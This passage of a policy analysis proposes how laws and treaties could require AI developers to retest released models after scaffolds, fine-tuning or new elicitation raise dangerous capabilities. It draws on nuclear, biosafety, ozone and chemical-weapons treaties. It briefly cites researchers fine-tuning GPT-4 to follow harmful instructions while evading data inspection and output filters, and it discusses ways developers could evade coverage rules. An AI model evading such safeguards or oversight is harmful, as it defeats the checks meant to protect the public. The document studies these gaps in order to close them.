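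Companies might try to escape by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. They take more seriously the objection that models well behind the frontier may also become dangerous, and they concede that they have no very good answer for the developers of those models.

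The hobbyist and the three-person firm would also remain outside the law, since neither spends close to $1 billion. The approach still works for their modifications of a large company's model, provided that the company has to look for gains caused by others. It works badly if the model came from a small developer or one that no longer exists. Goemans and colleagues similarly find that entity governance works poorly for open-weight models, and warn that it can turn into box-ticking. They add that licensing requirements may favour established companies. A high spending threshold largely avoids that problem because it adds duties only for the largest companies.

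### What cloud hosts can contribute

Most people who run a large model for a long time rent the computers to do it, so the company that owns those computers might notice things that nobody else can. Goemans and colleagues consider several forms of cloud governance, in which hosts could check customers' identities, scan the content of their work for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns of computation, such as the sustained heavy use that a search for software flaws might require.

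Each method has a serious weakness. Critics say identity checks conflict with some privacy rules. Scanning is most practical when the host serves the model and can wait for an automatic warning before keeping records. If a customer rents bare hardware and runs its own copy, scanning might require new techniques for inspecting data without exposing it. Patterns of computation reveal less about a customer's private work, but a dangerous search may not stand out, since many legitimate customers also run models for days at a time. Goemans and colleagues think combining signals is more promising. A content warning and a sudden increase in computation could together justify a closer look, unless they fit the known business of a verified customer.

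A host can see that someone is using a lot of computing power, but that isn't re-evaluation, because the host can't tell from it whether a new scaffold has doubled a model's success at hacking. A host is more useful for passing on warning signs, and for enforcing a restriction after someone else has done the testing.

### Dividing the duty

A single rule for all these actors would either overload the small ones or let the large ones off. It makes more sense to require the original developer to re-test its model whenever it learns, or would have learned through reasonable monitoring, that an outsider has materially increased one of the model's dangerous abilities. The developer did not cause the gain, but it has the earlier results and the testers. This also keeps the regulatory burden on big companies that can bear it and away from users, as Caputo says the older focus on pre-training did.

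The three-person firm would then have a much smaller duty. If it already has a result suggesting that its scaffold makes a model dangerous, it should report that result and make the scaffold available for testing. A larger company that sells a specialised hacking agent should evaluate the complete product itself. The original developer can test the published version of its model but has no power over the hobbyist's fine-tuned copy.

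A public institute should be the backstop. It could test a model whose developer has closed down or is beyond the regulator's reach, and work with security agencies on restricted data that a company may not see. AISI has shown that a government body can run such tests, but the institute would need enough staff and, for closed models, access to the model. If it also had to test every small developer's model, it would soon face the same queue as the modifiers.

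The main objection to this division is that it makes the developer responsible for the actions of strangers, and the developer may respond by forbidding useful modifications. Williams and colleagues raise this risk for any rule that puts the burden on the original developer. Limiting the duty to material gains in a few dangerous abilities would reduce the risk, since a developer would have no reason to forbid a modification that only improves translation.

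### Remedies for hosted models

After a bad test result, a developer can usually do something less drastic than withdrawing a hosted model, and the best measure depends on where the gain came from. If the danger comes from very long runs, the developer can limit tokens per task for unverified customers. If it comes from fine-tuning, the developer can screen the training data and withdraw access from customers who train the model on, say, material about chemical weapons. Williams and colleagues also mention banning customers from fine-tuning with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10% of that used in the original training, unless the developer makes extra checks. That limit seems far too high to guard against capability gains, since fine-tuning with less than 1% can produce them.

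Scaffolds are harder to block because their requests may look like ordinary programming work. Developers also have to watch for users who disguise the purpose of their fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface to follow harmful instructions and evaded both the data inspection and the input and output filters. Evaluators therefore need to test each restriction by trying to achieve the dangerous result despite it.

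The developer also can't withdraw the scaffold. As Goemans and colleagues note, a scaffold spreads freely once people know how to build it, and it may work with a competitor's model too. If the first developer restricts access and tells nobody, attackers can move to another service whose provider hasn't repeated its tests. The developer should therefore report the result to the regulator, which can alert other providers.

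### Remedies for open-weight models

The developer has far fewer options with an open-weight model because nobody can recall it. A repository can delete a dangerous version, which makes it somewhat harder for casual users to find. A licence can forbid dangerous uses, though criminals are unlikely to comply. Under the guidelines, a proportionate safety restriction doesn't remove a model's open-source status.

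Re-evaluating such a model is still worthwhile if someone can use the result. If testers find that a new scaffold lets an open model exploit a common type of software flaw, maintainers of the affected software can fix it, and network operators can prepare for more attacks. If the finding concerns biology, governments can tighten controls on the physical materials. Goemans and colleagues give the example of companies that make DNA to order, which can screen requests for dangerous sequences. These measures also protect against other models with the same ability. Testers should normally inform the defenders first and publish the details later, because attackers can use a public report that names the model and the scaffold to find out what to download.

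If the result shows that a developer underestimated what outsiders would achieve with its last model, the developer should also allow for larger gains in the next model, or offer that model only as a hosted service until the developer knows more.

### Should open-weight models need a larger margin?

Tse and colleagues would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured capability than a hosted one. Williams and colleagues suggest that regulators require larger "buffers" from a developer that intends to permit certain modifications. A developer that publishes its weights in effect permits every modification. In the earlier example with a doubling time of four months, six-monthly tests of a hosted model required a margin of about 2.8. If people keep using an open-weight model for three years, attainable capability doubles nine times, so the margin has to be 512.

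The calculation shows why a margin designed for six-monthly tests is too small for a model that nobody can withdraw. The figure of 512 should not be taken literally, because the formula sets no limit on how long gains continue.

The main objection to larger margins is that they would burden open research for an uncertain benefit. A university or small company may be unable to pay for months of expert testing. Open models also help with safety. Williams and colleagues note that downstream developers find and fix safety problems, and those with the weights may be better able to do so than those who only have access through an interface. The benefit is uncertain because the right margin is partly guesswork, and because an attacker who can't get one open model may find another just as good.

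These are good reasons not to apply a large margin to every open model or every ability. However, a larger margin makes little difference to a model far below the danger level. If a small model solves only 5% of the hacking tasks after serious fine-tuning and with a large token budget, it passes whether the limit is 45% or 20%. The burden falls mainly on the few developers whose models come close to enabling serious attacks or biological weapons, and most of them can afford the tests. A public institute could test the occasional strong model from a university. The argument that attackers will find another model is sound only if an equally dangerous one is already public, and a developer that uses this argument should have to name that model and show the comparison.

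## How have other treaties kept their coverage up to date?

An international agreement on AI would be harder to update than a national law, because treaty changes normally bind only the states that ratify them. Negotiators have faced this problem, at a slower pace, with nuclear plants, genetically modified organisms, ozone-depleting chemicals and chemical weapons. The treaties on nuclear safety and modified organisms provide for states to re-examine individual plants or imports. The treaties on ozone and chemical weapons let the parties change technical limits or lists without ratifying a new text.

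### Re-examining a plant or an import

The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) applies to civil nuclear power plants on land. Article 14 requires each party to ensure that its plants undergo comprehensive safety assessments before construction and commissioning, and throughout their lives. Updates to the assessments must take account of "operating experience and significant new safety information", and the national regulator oversees their review.

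This comes close to a re-evaluation duty, because new information can require an update even if nobody has altered the plant. If engineers at one plant find that a type of valve wears out faster than expected, every other plant with that valve has a reason to update its assessment. Article 19 requires programmes that collect operating experience and share the important parts with other operators.

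The Convention also covers plants that were already running when it took effect. Under Article 6, each party had to have them reviewed as soon as possible and urgently make all reasonably practicable improvements. If it could not bring a plant up to standard, it was to plan a shutdown, though it could consider energy supply and economic effects when deciding the timing. By contrast, the EU's AI Act gives providers of older models extra time to comply.

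Article 14 doesn't specify how often a plant needs a new assessment. Many national regulators fill this gap with a periodic safety review, usually every ten years, which compares the whole plant with current standards as well as those it was built to. The Convention sets a deadline only for reporting. The parties meet at least every three years for a peer review, which the IAEA calls the Convention's "main innovative and dynamic element". Each party submits a report that the others can question and comment on.

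The Convention is limited because each state remains the judge of its own plants. Other parties can ask awkward questions, but the debates are confidential and the public summary requires consensus. If parties disagree about what the Convention requires, they have to consult one another. The preamble calls the treaty an "incentive Convention", and it commits the parties to general principles instead of detailed standards. This makes updating easier, since experts can revise the detailed international guidelines without amending the treaty.

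The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, an agreement under the Convention on Biological Diversity, covers decisions about importing living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. Article 12 lets an importing country change an earlier decision at any time because of new scientific information about possible harm to biodiversity, taking risks to human health into account. The country must give its reasons within 30 days to anyone who had previously notified it of shipments, and to the Biosafety Clearing-House, an information exchange.

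The exporting country, or whoever notified the shipment, can also ask for a review if more scientific or technical information has become available, or if a "change in circumstances" may affect the result of the risk assessment. The importing country must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons, but it doesn't have to change its decision.

That deadline is worth copying because it requires a government to respond to new evidence before anyone has proved it right. The European Commission has no such duty when the AI Act's scientific panel sends an alert. Requiring the Commission to answer with reasons by a set date would at least let others see when it has not acted.

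Article 12 has a serious gap, however. The importing country "may" review a decision when new information appears, but it has no duty to do so unless the exporting side asks. Exporters usually want fewer restrictions, so the right to an answer is most useful for challenging a refusal. The article gives no such right to a neighbouring country worried about seeds spreading across the border, or to the scientist who discovered the danger. Outsiders like these may be the first to notice that an AI model has gained a capability.

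### Tightening limits without a new ratification

Unlike the two procedures above, the one in the Montreal Protocol can change the treaty's own rules. This 1987 agreement limits the production and consumption of substances that damage the ozone layer. Under *Article 6*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, the parties have had to assess the treaty's controls at least every four years since 1990. They must appoint expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report.

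*Article 2*, also published by UNEP, allows the parties to adopt "adjustments" based on these assessments. An adjustment can revise the figure for how much damage a substance does to the ozone layer, or require larger or earlier cuts in its production. The secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties must try to reach consensus, but they can vote as a last resort.

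A proposal then needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of those cast by developing countries that qualify for special treatment under Article 5 and a majority of those cast by the other parties. If 100 Article 5 countries and 50 others vote, at least 100 must be in favour, including at least 51 from the first group and 26 from the second. A proposal supported by all 100 Article 5 countries but only 25 of the others would fail, despite winning 125 of the 150 votes.

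The original rule required the countries in favour to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. A later amendment replaced this requirement with the two majorities, so the biggest consumers no longer had extra weight and each group could block proposals.

An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. The notice also takes time to issue. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), changes adopted on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) shows a similar delay for the first round, from 29 June 1990 to 7 March 1991. Counting the six months before the meeting, a proposal takes about 14 months to become binding.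 The parties have used the procedure often, and UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists rounds in 1990, 1992, 1995 and 1997.

Adding a new substance requires an amendment, not an adjustment, and Article 2 refers the parties to the amendment procedure in the Vienna Convention, the Protocol's parent treaty. Under *Article 9* of that convention, as published by UNEP, two-thirds of the Protocol's voting parties can adopt an amendment if consensus fails. The amendment takes effect 90 days after two-thirds of all the Protocol's parties have accepted it, and binds only the parties that have accepted it. Parties have no deadline for accepting it.

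It makes political sense to treat new gases differently from those already covered. A government that has accepted limits on one gas can expect them to get stricter, but controls on another may affect an industry that its parliament never considered. The drawback is that adding a gas takes longer. UNEP's *Decision II/16* records that, as early as 1990, the parties asked for a review of Article 9 to speed up amendments to protocols. The current text still requires each state's acceptance. An AI agreement with the same division could tighten its rules for covered models fairly quickly, but a model outside the original categories might remain uncovered for years.

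### A broad ban beside a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, largely avoids this problem because its ban does not depend on a list of chemicals. Article II instead defines chemical weapons by purpose, which is known as the general-purpose criterion. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and in a type and quantity suited to that purpose. Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's lists, but its use as a weapon in Syria was still a breach, as Chemistry World explains.

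The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty, routinely monitors the chemicals on these lists, called schedules. States may keep small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group, but the OPCW monitors them down to milligrams. Its *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) confirms that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". A poison missing from the schedules is therefore still illegal as a weapon, but its secret production is harder to notice.

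States can change the schedules much more easily than the treaty itself. Under the Convention's *Article XV*, one vote against an ordinary amendment is enough to defeat it, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify it. A change to the schedules follows a simpler procedure:

1. Any party can send a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, has 90 days to recommend adoption or rejection.
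3. All parties then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands.
4. An approved change normally takes effect for every party 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

If a party objects, the full Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session. It seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if that fails, so one party can delay a change but not veto it. If no party objects, the process takes up to about a year, assuming the Director-General's 60 days run at the same time as the Council's 90.

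### How the Novichok agents joined the list

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its schedules of chemicals after an attack with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) reports that the OPCW's scientific advisers had considered these agents in 2011, but published descriptions of their chemical structure disagreed and nobody could verify them, so the schedules stayed as they were.

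On 4 March 2018, an attacker poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. In April, several governments called for action at the OPCW, and Russia asked the Director-General to draft a change to the schedules. But only a formal proposal from a party could start the procedure, and some of those calling for a change apparently didn't realise this. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury, on 30 June, killed one person. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted a proposal in October, more than seven months after the attack.

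OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records most of the steps that followed.

| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | Three states submit the proposal | 0 |
| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General circulates an evaluation | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends adoption | 90 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 175 |
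| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts the change | 407 |
| 10 December 2019 | The Director-General notifies the parties | 420 |
| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect for all parties | 600 |

Russia had distanced itself from the Council's decision in January without blocking it. According to OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), Russia had also submitted a rival proposal, containing five groups of chemicals, on 29 November 2018. The Council rejected this proposal in February 2019, largely because one group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Burundi objected to the rejection. Russia later dropped the disputed group, and the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus.

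Russia's objection delayed the change by nearly eight months, since the original proposal could otherwise have taken effect in about mid-October 2019. Every party accepted the resulting change, including Russia, which Britain had blamed for the attack. The delay affected only monitoring, because the purpose-based definition already banned Novichoks as weapons.

The three states had tried to write an entry that chemists could not easily get around. They described two families of molecules, which Kelle estimates could include about 3 × 10^11 different structures, not counting those with ring-shaped parts. But in August 2020, two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent that was on none of the schedules. It combined features of several chemicals that the parties had just added. Kelle concludes that no list will ever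 be complete, however long or sophisticated.

### The procedures compared

| Procedure | What states re-examine | What starts it | Who decides | How long it takes | Does the result bind a dissenting state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Safety, Article 14 | The safety of a plant | Operating experience or new safety information, often with a ten-yearly national review | The state where the plant is, through its regulator | No fixed period, but states report at least every three years | No international decision on the plant, so other states can only comment |
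| Cartagena Protocol, Article 12 | A decision about imports | New scientific information, or a request from the exporting side | The importing country | 30 days to announce a changed decision, 90 to answer a request | The exporter must accept it for imports into that country |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | Limits on listed substances | A proposal based on the regular scientific assessments | The parties, by consensus or a two-thirds vote with two group majorities | About 14 months from proposal to effect | Yes |
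| Montreal Protocol, new substance | The list of substances | A proposal from a party | The parties, followed by each state's acceptance | No time limit | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, schedules | Lists of monitored chemicals | A proposal from a party | The Executive Council if nobody objects, otherwise the Conference | Up to about a year without an objection, 20 months for the Novichoks | Yes |

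Decisions are fastest when a single government makes them. An importing country can restrict a modified seed on the day it receives new evidence, but the restriction applies only in that country. Changes that bind every party take about a year or more, partly because governments need time to adapt their own laws. *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), describes how officials consulted industry and changed national regulations by 7 June 2020. Retesting an AI model would not normally require new legislation, so it would not need such a waiting period.

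### Where the comparison with AI fails

A Novichok molecule is no more toxic today than it was in 2018, though scientists may learn more about it and chemists may invent related compounds. A reactor does change as it ages, but its operator can inspect it and usually has some warning. An AI model can become much better at hacking when an outsider builds a scaffold for it, and the developer may get no warning.

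New elicitation methods fit the older treaties better because they are like a new study showing that a chemical is more harmful than people thought. For scaffolds, the closest wording is the Cartagena Protocol's "change in circumstances", which covers changes around the organism as well as new knowledge about it. But the Protocol uses this wording only for requests from the exporting side.

Defining a ban by purpose is also less useful for AI. It works for chemical weapons because the treaty has to distinguish poisons from pesticides and medicines, which are sometimes made from the same ingredients. A similar rule could outlaw using a model for a cyberattack, but it would not identify which models need to be tested again. An AI agreement would need a broad definition based on capability to do that.

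The Novichok change also cost unusually little. Australian officials found that nobody in the country had any current or past interest in making or using the chemicals. By contrast, a popular AI model may have millions of users, and restricting it would cost its developer money. The ozone treaty shows that states can agree to binding limits on products with large markets, but they could spread those reductions over several years. A government that learns a model can help people build a biological weapon can't remove the danger that slowly.

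The biggest difference is that AI capability may grow much faster than these treaties can be updated. If enhancements double attainable capability every four months, as in the earlier illustrative example, capability grows eightfold in a year, about elevenfold in the 14 months that an ozone adjustment takes, and 32-fold in the 20 months between the Novichok proposal and its taking effect. Growth may not continue at that rate for so long, but if it did, a safety margin of 6 would run out after about ten months, before even an uncontested change to the chemical schedules was certain to take effect. A hosted model might have left the market by then, while copies of an open-weight model could still be in use.

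## How could an international agreement make coverage follow capability?

An international agreement could keep up with capability gains after release if a technical body could add a model to the list of those covered based on test results, and if listing a model obliged a state only to have it retested and to act on a bad result. No such agreement exists yet.

### What governments and companies have agreed so far

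At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models across the AI lifecycle, including before deployment. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. The lifecycle continues after release, so never reassessing a released model seems inconsistent with the first promise. But the commitments are voluntary and don't specify an event or interval that requires a new test. Companies have filled that gap in different ways, as the safety frameworks compared earlier show.

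The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, comes closer to a binding duty. It directs states to require testing, where appropriate, before an AI system is first used and when it is significantly modified. A third party's scaffold or a better prompting method is hard to count as a significant modification, and the Convention sets no testing interval. No binding international agreement appears to require a new test only because a released model has become more capable.

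The United States and China began talks on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. His remark did not mention testing after release.

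After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the governments did not put this into any written statement. They scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's United Daily News group. The Shenzhen meeting produced no reported commitment to test released models again.

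### Why coverage fixed at the training run falls behind

According to Caputo, the advantages of compute thresholds depend on scaled-up pre-training remaining the main source of progress. This matters for an international agreement because negotiators may be tempted to copy the thresholds in existing laws.

Caputo uses the term "pretraining frontier" for the most that pre-training can achieve with current resources. If developers pass that frontier by other means, such as longer reasoning during use, a compute threshold no longer measures what makes their models dangerous, and more companies can compete without huge training runs. When Caputo wrote in January 2025, some researchers thought that pre-training was already reaching its limits and others disagreed. The argument holds either way, because a compute threshold misses gains from other sources even if pre-training keeps improving.

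Goemans and colleagues describe three ways rules based on the model alone can fail. Developers may miss a dangerous capability, they may find it but be unable to make it safe, or the harm from missing it may grow. An international agreement makes the first failure more serious, because people in other countries bear part of the risk from a test they had no say in.

A fixed threshold also loses strength as training methods improve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. To keep covering models of the same capability, a threshold T would have to fall after t years to:

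T / 3^t

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore have to drop to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. A treaty with a fixed threshold would fall behind both this drift, which affects new models, and changes in scaffolds and elicitation, which affect old ones.

Caputo notes that the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 US executive order was meant to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined something better. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A temporary number in a treaty could last much longer, since replacing it might require every party's consent.

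### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until it is safe to do so. They drafted a full treaty, with commentary, for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty is a ban with inspections, not a re-evaluation duty, but like such a duty it has to define which models and activities it covers.

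The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans runs above 10^23 FLOP that further train a model that existed before the agreement, which it calls "post-training". Only runs above 10^22 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. All these figures are the researchers' best guesses.

The post-training limit is much stricter than the EU's one-third rule. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold is a hundred times MIRI's limit. The draft would make it illegal to fine-tune that model with 1% of its original compute, but would require no approval for fine-tuning with 0.01%, or 3 × 10^21 FLOP, although Davidson and colleagues found that training with so little compute can sometimes bring large gains.

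Scher and colleagues would leave small training runs alone partly because models trained with about 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed innocuous. That is a good reason to exempt small new models, but it doesn't show that adding the same amount of training to a much stronger model is harmless.

Small clusters create a further gap. The draft exempts from monitoring any group of chips no more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster could reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. At the same speed it would reach the post-training limit in 73 days, which is slow but easily feasible for a company willing to wait.

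The draft covers gains that leave the weights unchanged much less. Its definition of frontier development methods excludes prompting and other methods that do not change a model's parameters. The commentary on restricted research mentions algorithms for inference, but the article's examples concern training methods and chips. A hobbyist's scaffold would probably remain legal unless the agreement's technical body extended the restrictions.

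The agreement would also allow people to run existing models. Inspectors would mainly check that data centres are using their chips for inference and not for training, so a user could use 50 million tokens on a hacking task without breaking the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model could cause a catastrophe through inference, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures. In August 2025 they thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. That judgement is more than a year old, and a treaty needs some way to revisit it.

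Article XIII of the draft comes closest to a re-evaluation duty. It lets the technical body require tests of models that developers have trained within the limits, and the commentary says that the body should follow progress in elicitation, since a new prompting method might greatly improve an old model. But the tests are meant to show whether the treaty's thresholds need changing, and they don't require any developer to reconsider a release. As worded, the article also excludes models that existed before the agreement and have had no declared training since. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so some of the strongest models in use could be exempt from these tests.

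They would prefer to limit capability directly, but chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. This reason no longer applies after release, when testers can examine the model. A treaty can therefore use compute before training and measured capability afterwards.

The draft's procedure for changing thresholds is worth copying. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a compute threshold immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves it. This is far faster than the procedures in the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Montreal Protocol, though either country could end the change with a veto.

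### Five ways to define coverage

An agreement could base coverage on training compute and require the developer to add each round of fine-tuning to the original total, as the EU guidelines and California's SB 53 already do. This rule is clear and takes little work to apply, but a scaffold adds nothing to the total, and most fine-tuning adds less than 1%.

Adding inference compute to the total would hardly change it. A model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token needs roughly 80 billion operations per token, so a task with 50 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 operations, a millionth of a 4 × 10^24 FLOP training run. Yet in AISI's tests, a larger token budget multiplied one model's time horizon by six.

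*Measured capability.* The treaty covers any model that can do something dangerous, such as complete a set of hacking tasks. This targets dangerous capability directly, but the boundary is only as clear as the test. Suppose the treaty covers models with a time horizon of at least one hour. The AISI model just mentioned had a horizon of 40 minutes with the smaller token budget and four hours with the larger one, so it would be covered only if tested with the larger budget. The treaty would have to specify the tasks, the token budget and the elicitation effort, and someone would have to keep all three up to date. A developer could avoid coverage by testing badly. Testing every model would also be very expensive, so a regulator needs a cheaper way to decide which ones to test.

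An agreement could cover *a model together with all its derivatives*, including its copies, its fine-tuned versions and the systems built on it. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have worked roughly like this. Coverage would extend automatically to a new scaffold on the day it appeared. The difficulty is proving that one model descends from another, because a company can rename an open-weight model, merge its weights with another model's, or train a new model on its outputs. If the two parents of a merged model come from different countries, each government may claim that the other is responsible. Costs stay reasonable if testers examine only the most dangerous derivatives they can find, but not if they have to examine them all.

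A treaty could regulate the developer as an entity, covering everything done by companies above a certain size, as Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed for national law. Few companies would be covered, and they could not escape the treaty by renaming a product. But a state could shelter a company by splitting it into parts below the threshold, and a military laboratory may have no published budget to compare with the threshold. Wilf-Townsend argues that if models start to learn while people use them, users will cause more of the changes, and rules about the developer's conduct will matter less. The treaty would also miss a small company whose model becomes dangerous with a good scaffold.

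A technical body of experts could keep a list of covered models. Everybody could see whether a model is listed, and the body could respond to any kind of gain, including one the negotiators did not foresee. But the body can only list models it knows about, and a company could release a slightly different version under a new name, much as the nerve agent used against Navalny fell outside the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. States may also fight over the entries, since a listing could hurt a company's sales abroad.

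| Coverage | Clarity | Ease of evasion | Speed after a gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, including later training | High | Easy, through scaffolds, distillation or more inference compute | Very slow, and usually no effect | Low |
| Measured capability | Depends on the test | Possible through weak elicitation | Fast once someone tests | High |
| Model and derivatives | High if descent is known | Moderate, through renaming, merging or distillation | Immediate | Low to high, depending on how many versions need tests |
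| Developer as an entity | Fairly high | Difficult for large companies, easy for state laboratories | Immediate for covered companies only | Moderate |
| Technical body's list | Very high | Moderate, unless the list covers derivatives | Days to years, depending on who can block an entry | Moderate |

The best solution seems to be a list of covered models that includes their derivatives. The agreement can list the largest models automatically based on training compute, before anyone has tested them, and add smaller ones based on capability results. The entity approach is still useful for deciding who must run the tests, but it is less suitable for defining coverage because the danger may come from a model whose developer is small or has closed down.

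### Three triggers and how they combine

Coverage determines which models have to be tested again, and the triggers determine when.

A change trigger applies when the developer alters the model, its tools or its token limits. The developer knows about the change in advance and can test it before release. But the trigger never applies to work done by outsiders.

A time trigger requires re-evaluation after a fixed period. It is the best protection against capability gains that nobody has noticed, but it can come far too late after a sudden jump.

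An elicitation trigger applies when anyone finds a better way to draw out what models can do. The discovery may involve a competitor's model, since the same scaffold often works with several models. A sharp fall in the price of inference could also count, because it lets more people afford long runs. This trigger responds to sudden jumps in capability, but only after somebody detects or reports them.

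An agreement should use all three and apply whichever comes first:

next test due = the earliest of (release of a material change; last full re-evaluation + 6 months; news of an advance + 14 days)

A short test after a change or an advance should not restart the six-month period. Otherwise a developer could postpone a thorough assessment indefinitely by making a small change every few months. The EU Code may have this weakness.

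A developer can't fully reassess its models whenever someone publishes a new scaffold. The technical body could try each promising method on a few reference models and notify developers only if the method clearly improved those models' performance on a dangerous task. Developers would then run a short test on their own models, because enhancements help some models much more than others.

### A model clause

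The clause below combines these choices, using illustrative numbers. The "warning level" is a test result set below the danger level to leave a safety margin. For example, if solving 60% of a set of hacking tasks would be dangerous, the warning level might be 45%.

1. This article covers any model whose training, including later training by its developer, used more than 10^25 FLOP. It also covers any model that the Technical Body lists because the model reaches the warning level for a dangerous capability under current test methods. Coverage extends to all versions derived from a covered model and all systems built on it.
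2. The Party with jurisdiction over the developer shall ensure that the developer re-evaluates the model (a) before releasing a change that could materially increase a dangerous capability; (b) within six months of the last full re-evaluation; and (c) on learning, from the Technical Body or through reasonable monitoring, of a scaffold, method or other advance that could do so.
3. Under 2(a) and 2(c), the developer shall first run a short test with the new tool or method, and under 2(c) it shall finish within 14 days. If the result reaches the warning level, the developer shall complete a full re-evaluation within 60 days of the short test.
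4. Until a full re-evaluation shows that the risk is acceptable, the developer shall withhold the change or restrict the dangerous use of a hosted model. For an open-weight model, the Party shall warn those who can defend against misuse.
5. The Party shall report any result at or above the warning level to the Technical Body within five days. The Technical Body shall warn the other Parties and protect confidential methods.
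6. If someone under another Party's jurisdiction modified the model, that Party shall ensure that the modifier supplies the modified version for testing. If no Party has jurisdiction over the developer, the Technical Body shall test the model where it can obtain access.
7. The duty in 2(b) ends when two consecutive full re-evaluations have placed the model below the warning level and at least three developers offer models that outscore it on every listed dangerous capability. The duties in 2(a) and 2(c) continue.

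Paragraph 7 ends only the scheduled tests because how dangerous a model is doesn't depend on its rank. But retesting a model that has passed two thorough tests and is no longer near the frontier is a poor use of a team's time until somebody finds a new way to improve the model.

The fixed warning level also prevents a developer from avoiding the duty through many small changes. If a model starts at 30% and each of ten updates adds two percentage points, a rule that compares each version with the previous one might never apply. Under the clause, the model would reach the warning level with the eighth update, at 46%.

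### Testing the clause on four cases

*A developer adds tools.* A company's hosted model solves 38% of the hacking tasks, and the company wants to let it run code and scan networks. The company must first run the short test with the new tools. If the model then solves 41%, the company can release the tools. If it solves 50%, the company must withhold them until a full re-evaluation shows that the risk is acceptable, perhaps because the company has limited the scanner to verified customers.

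The clause works well here because one company controls the change, the test and the release. Its weak point is the word "materially", which lets a careless company skip the short test. The technical body could reduce this risk by listing types of change that always require the test, such as giving a model permission to run code.

Suppose a hobbyist publishes a scaffold for a hosted model on 1 March, and the developer finds it on 8 March. The developer has until 22 March to finish the short test. The model solves 52% of the tasks with the scaffold, so the developer restricts hacking requests, and its government reports the result by 27 March. The full re-evaluation is due by 21 May. Meanwhile, the technical body can tell other developers to try the scaffold on their own models.

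The hobbyist has no duty. If neither the developer nor the technical body notices the scaffold, the next scheduled test could be almost six months away. Even then, testers would have to find the scaffold or build something equally good.

A developer in one country might release an open-weight model that a firm in another fine-tunes to find software flaws. The agreement still covers the new version as a derivative. If both countries have joined, the firm has to supply its version for testing, and the developer, which has the earlier test results, can compare the two versions.

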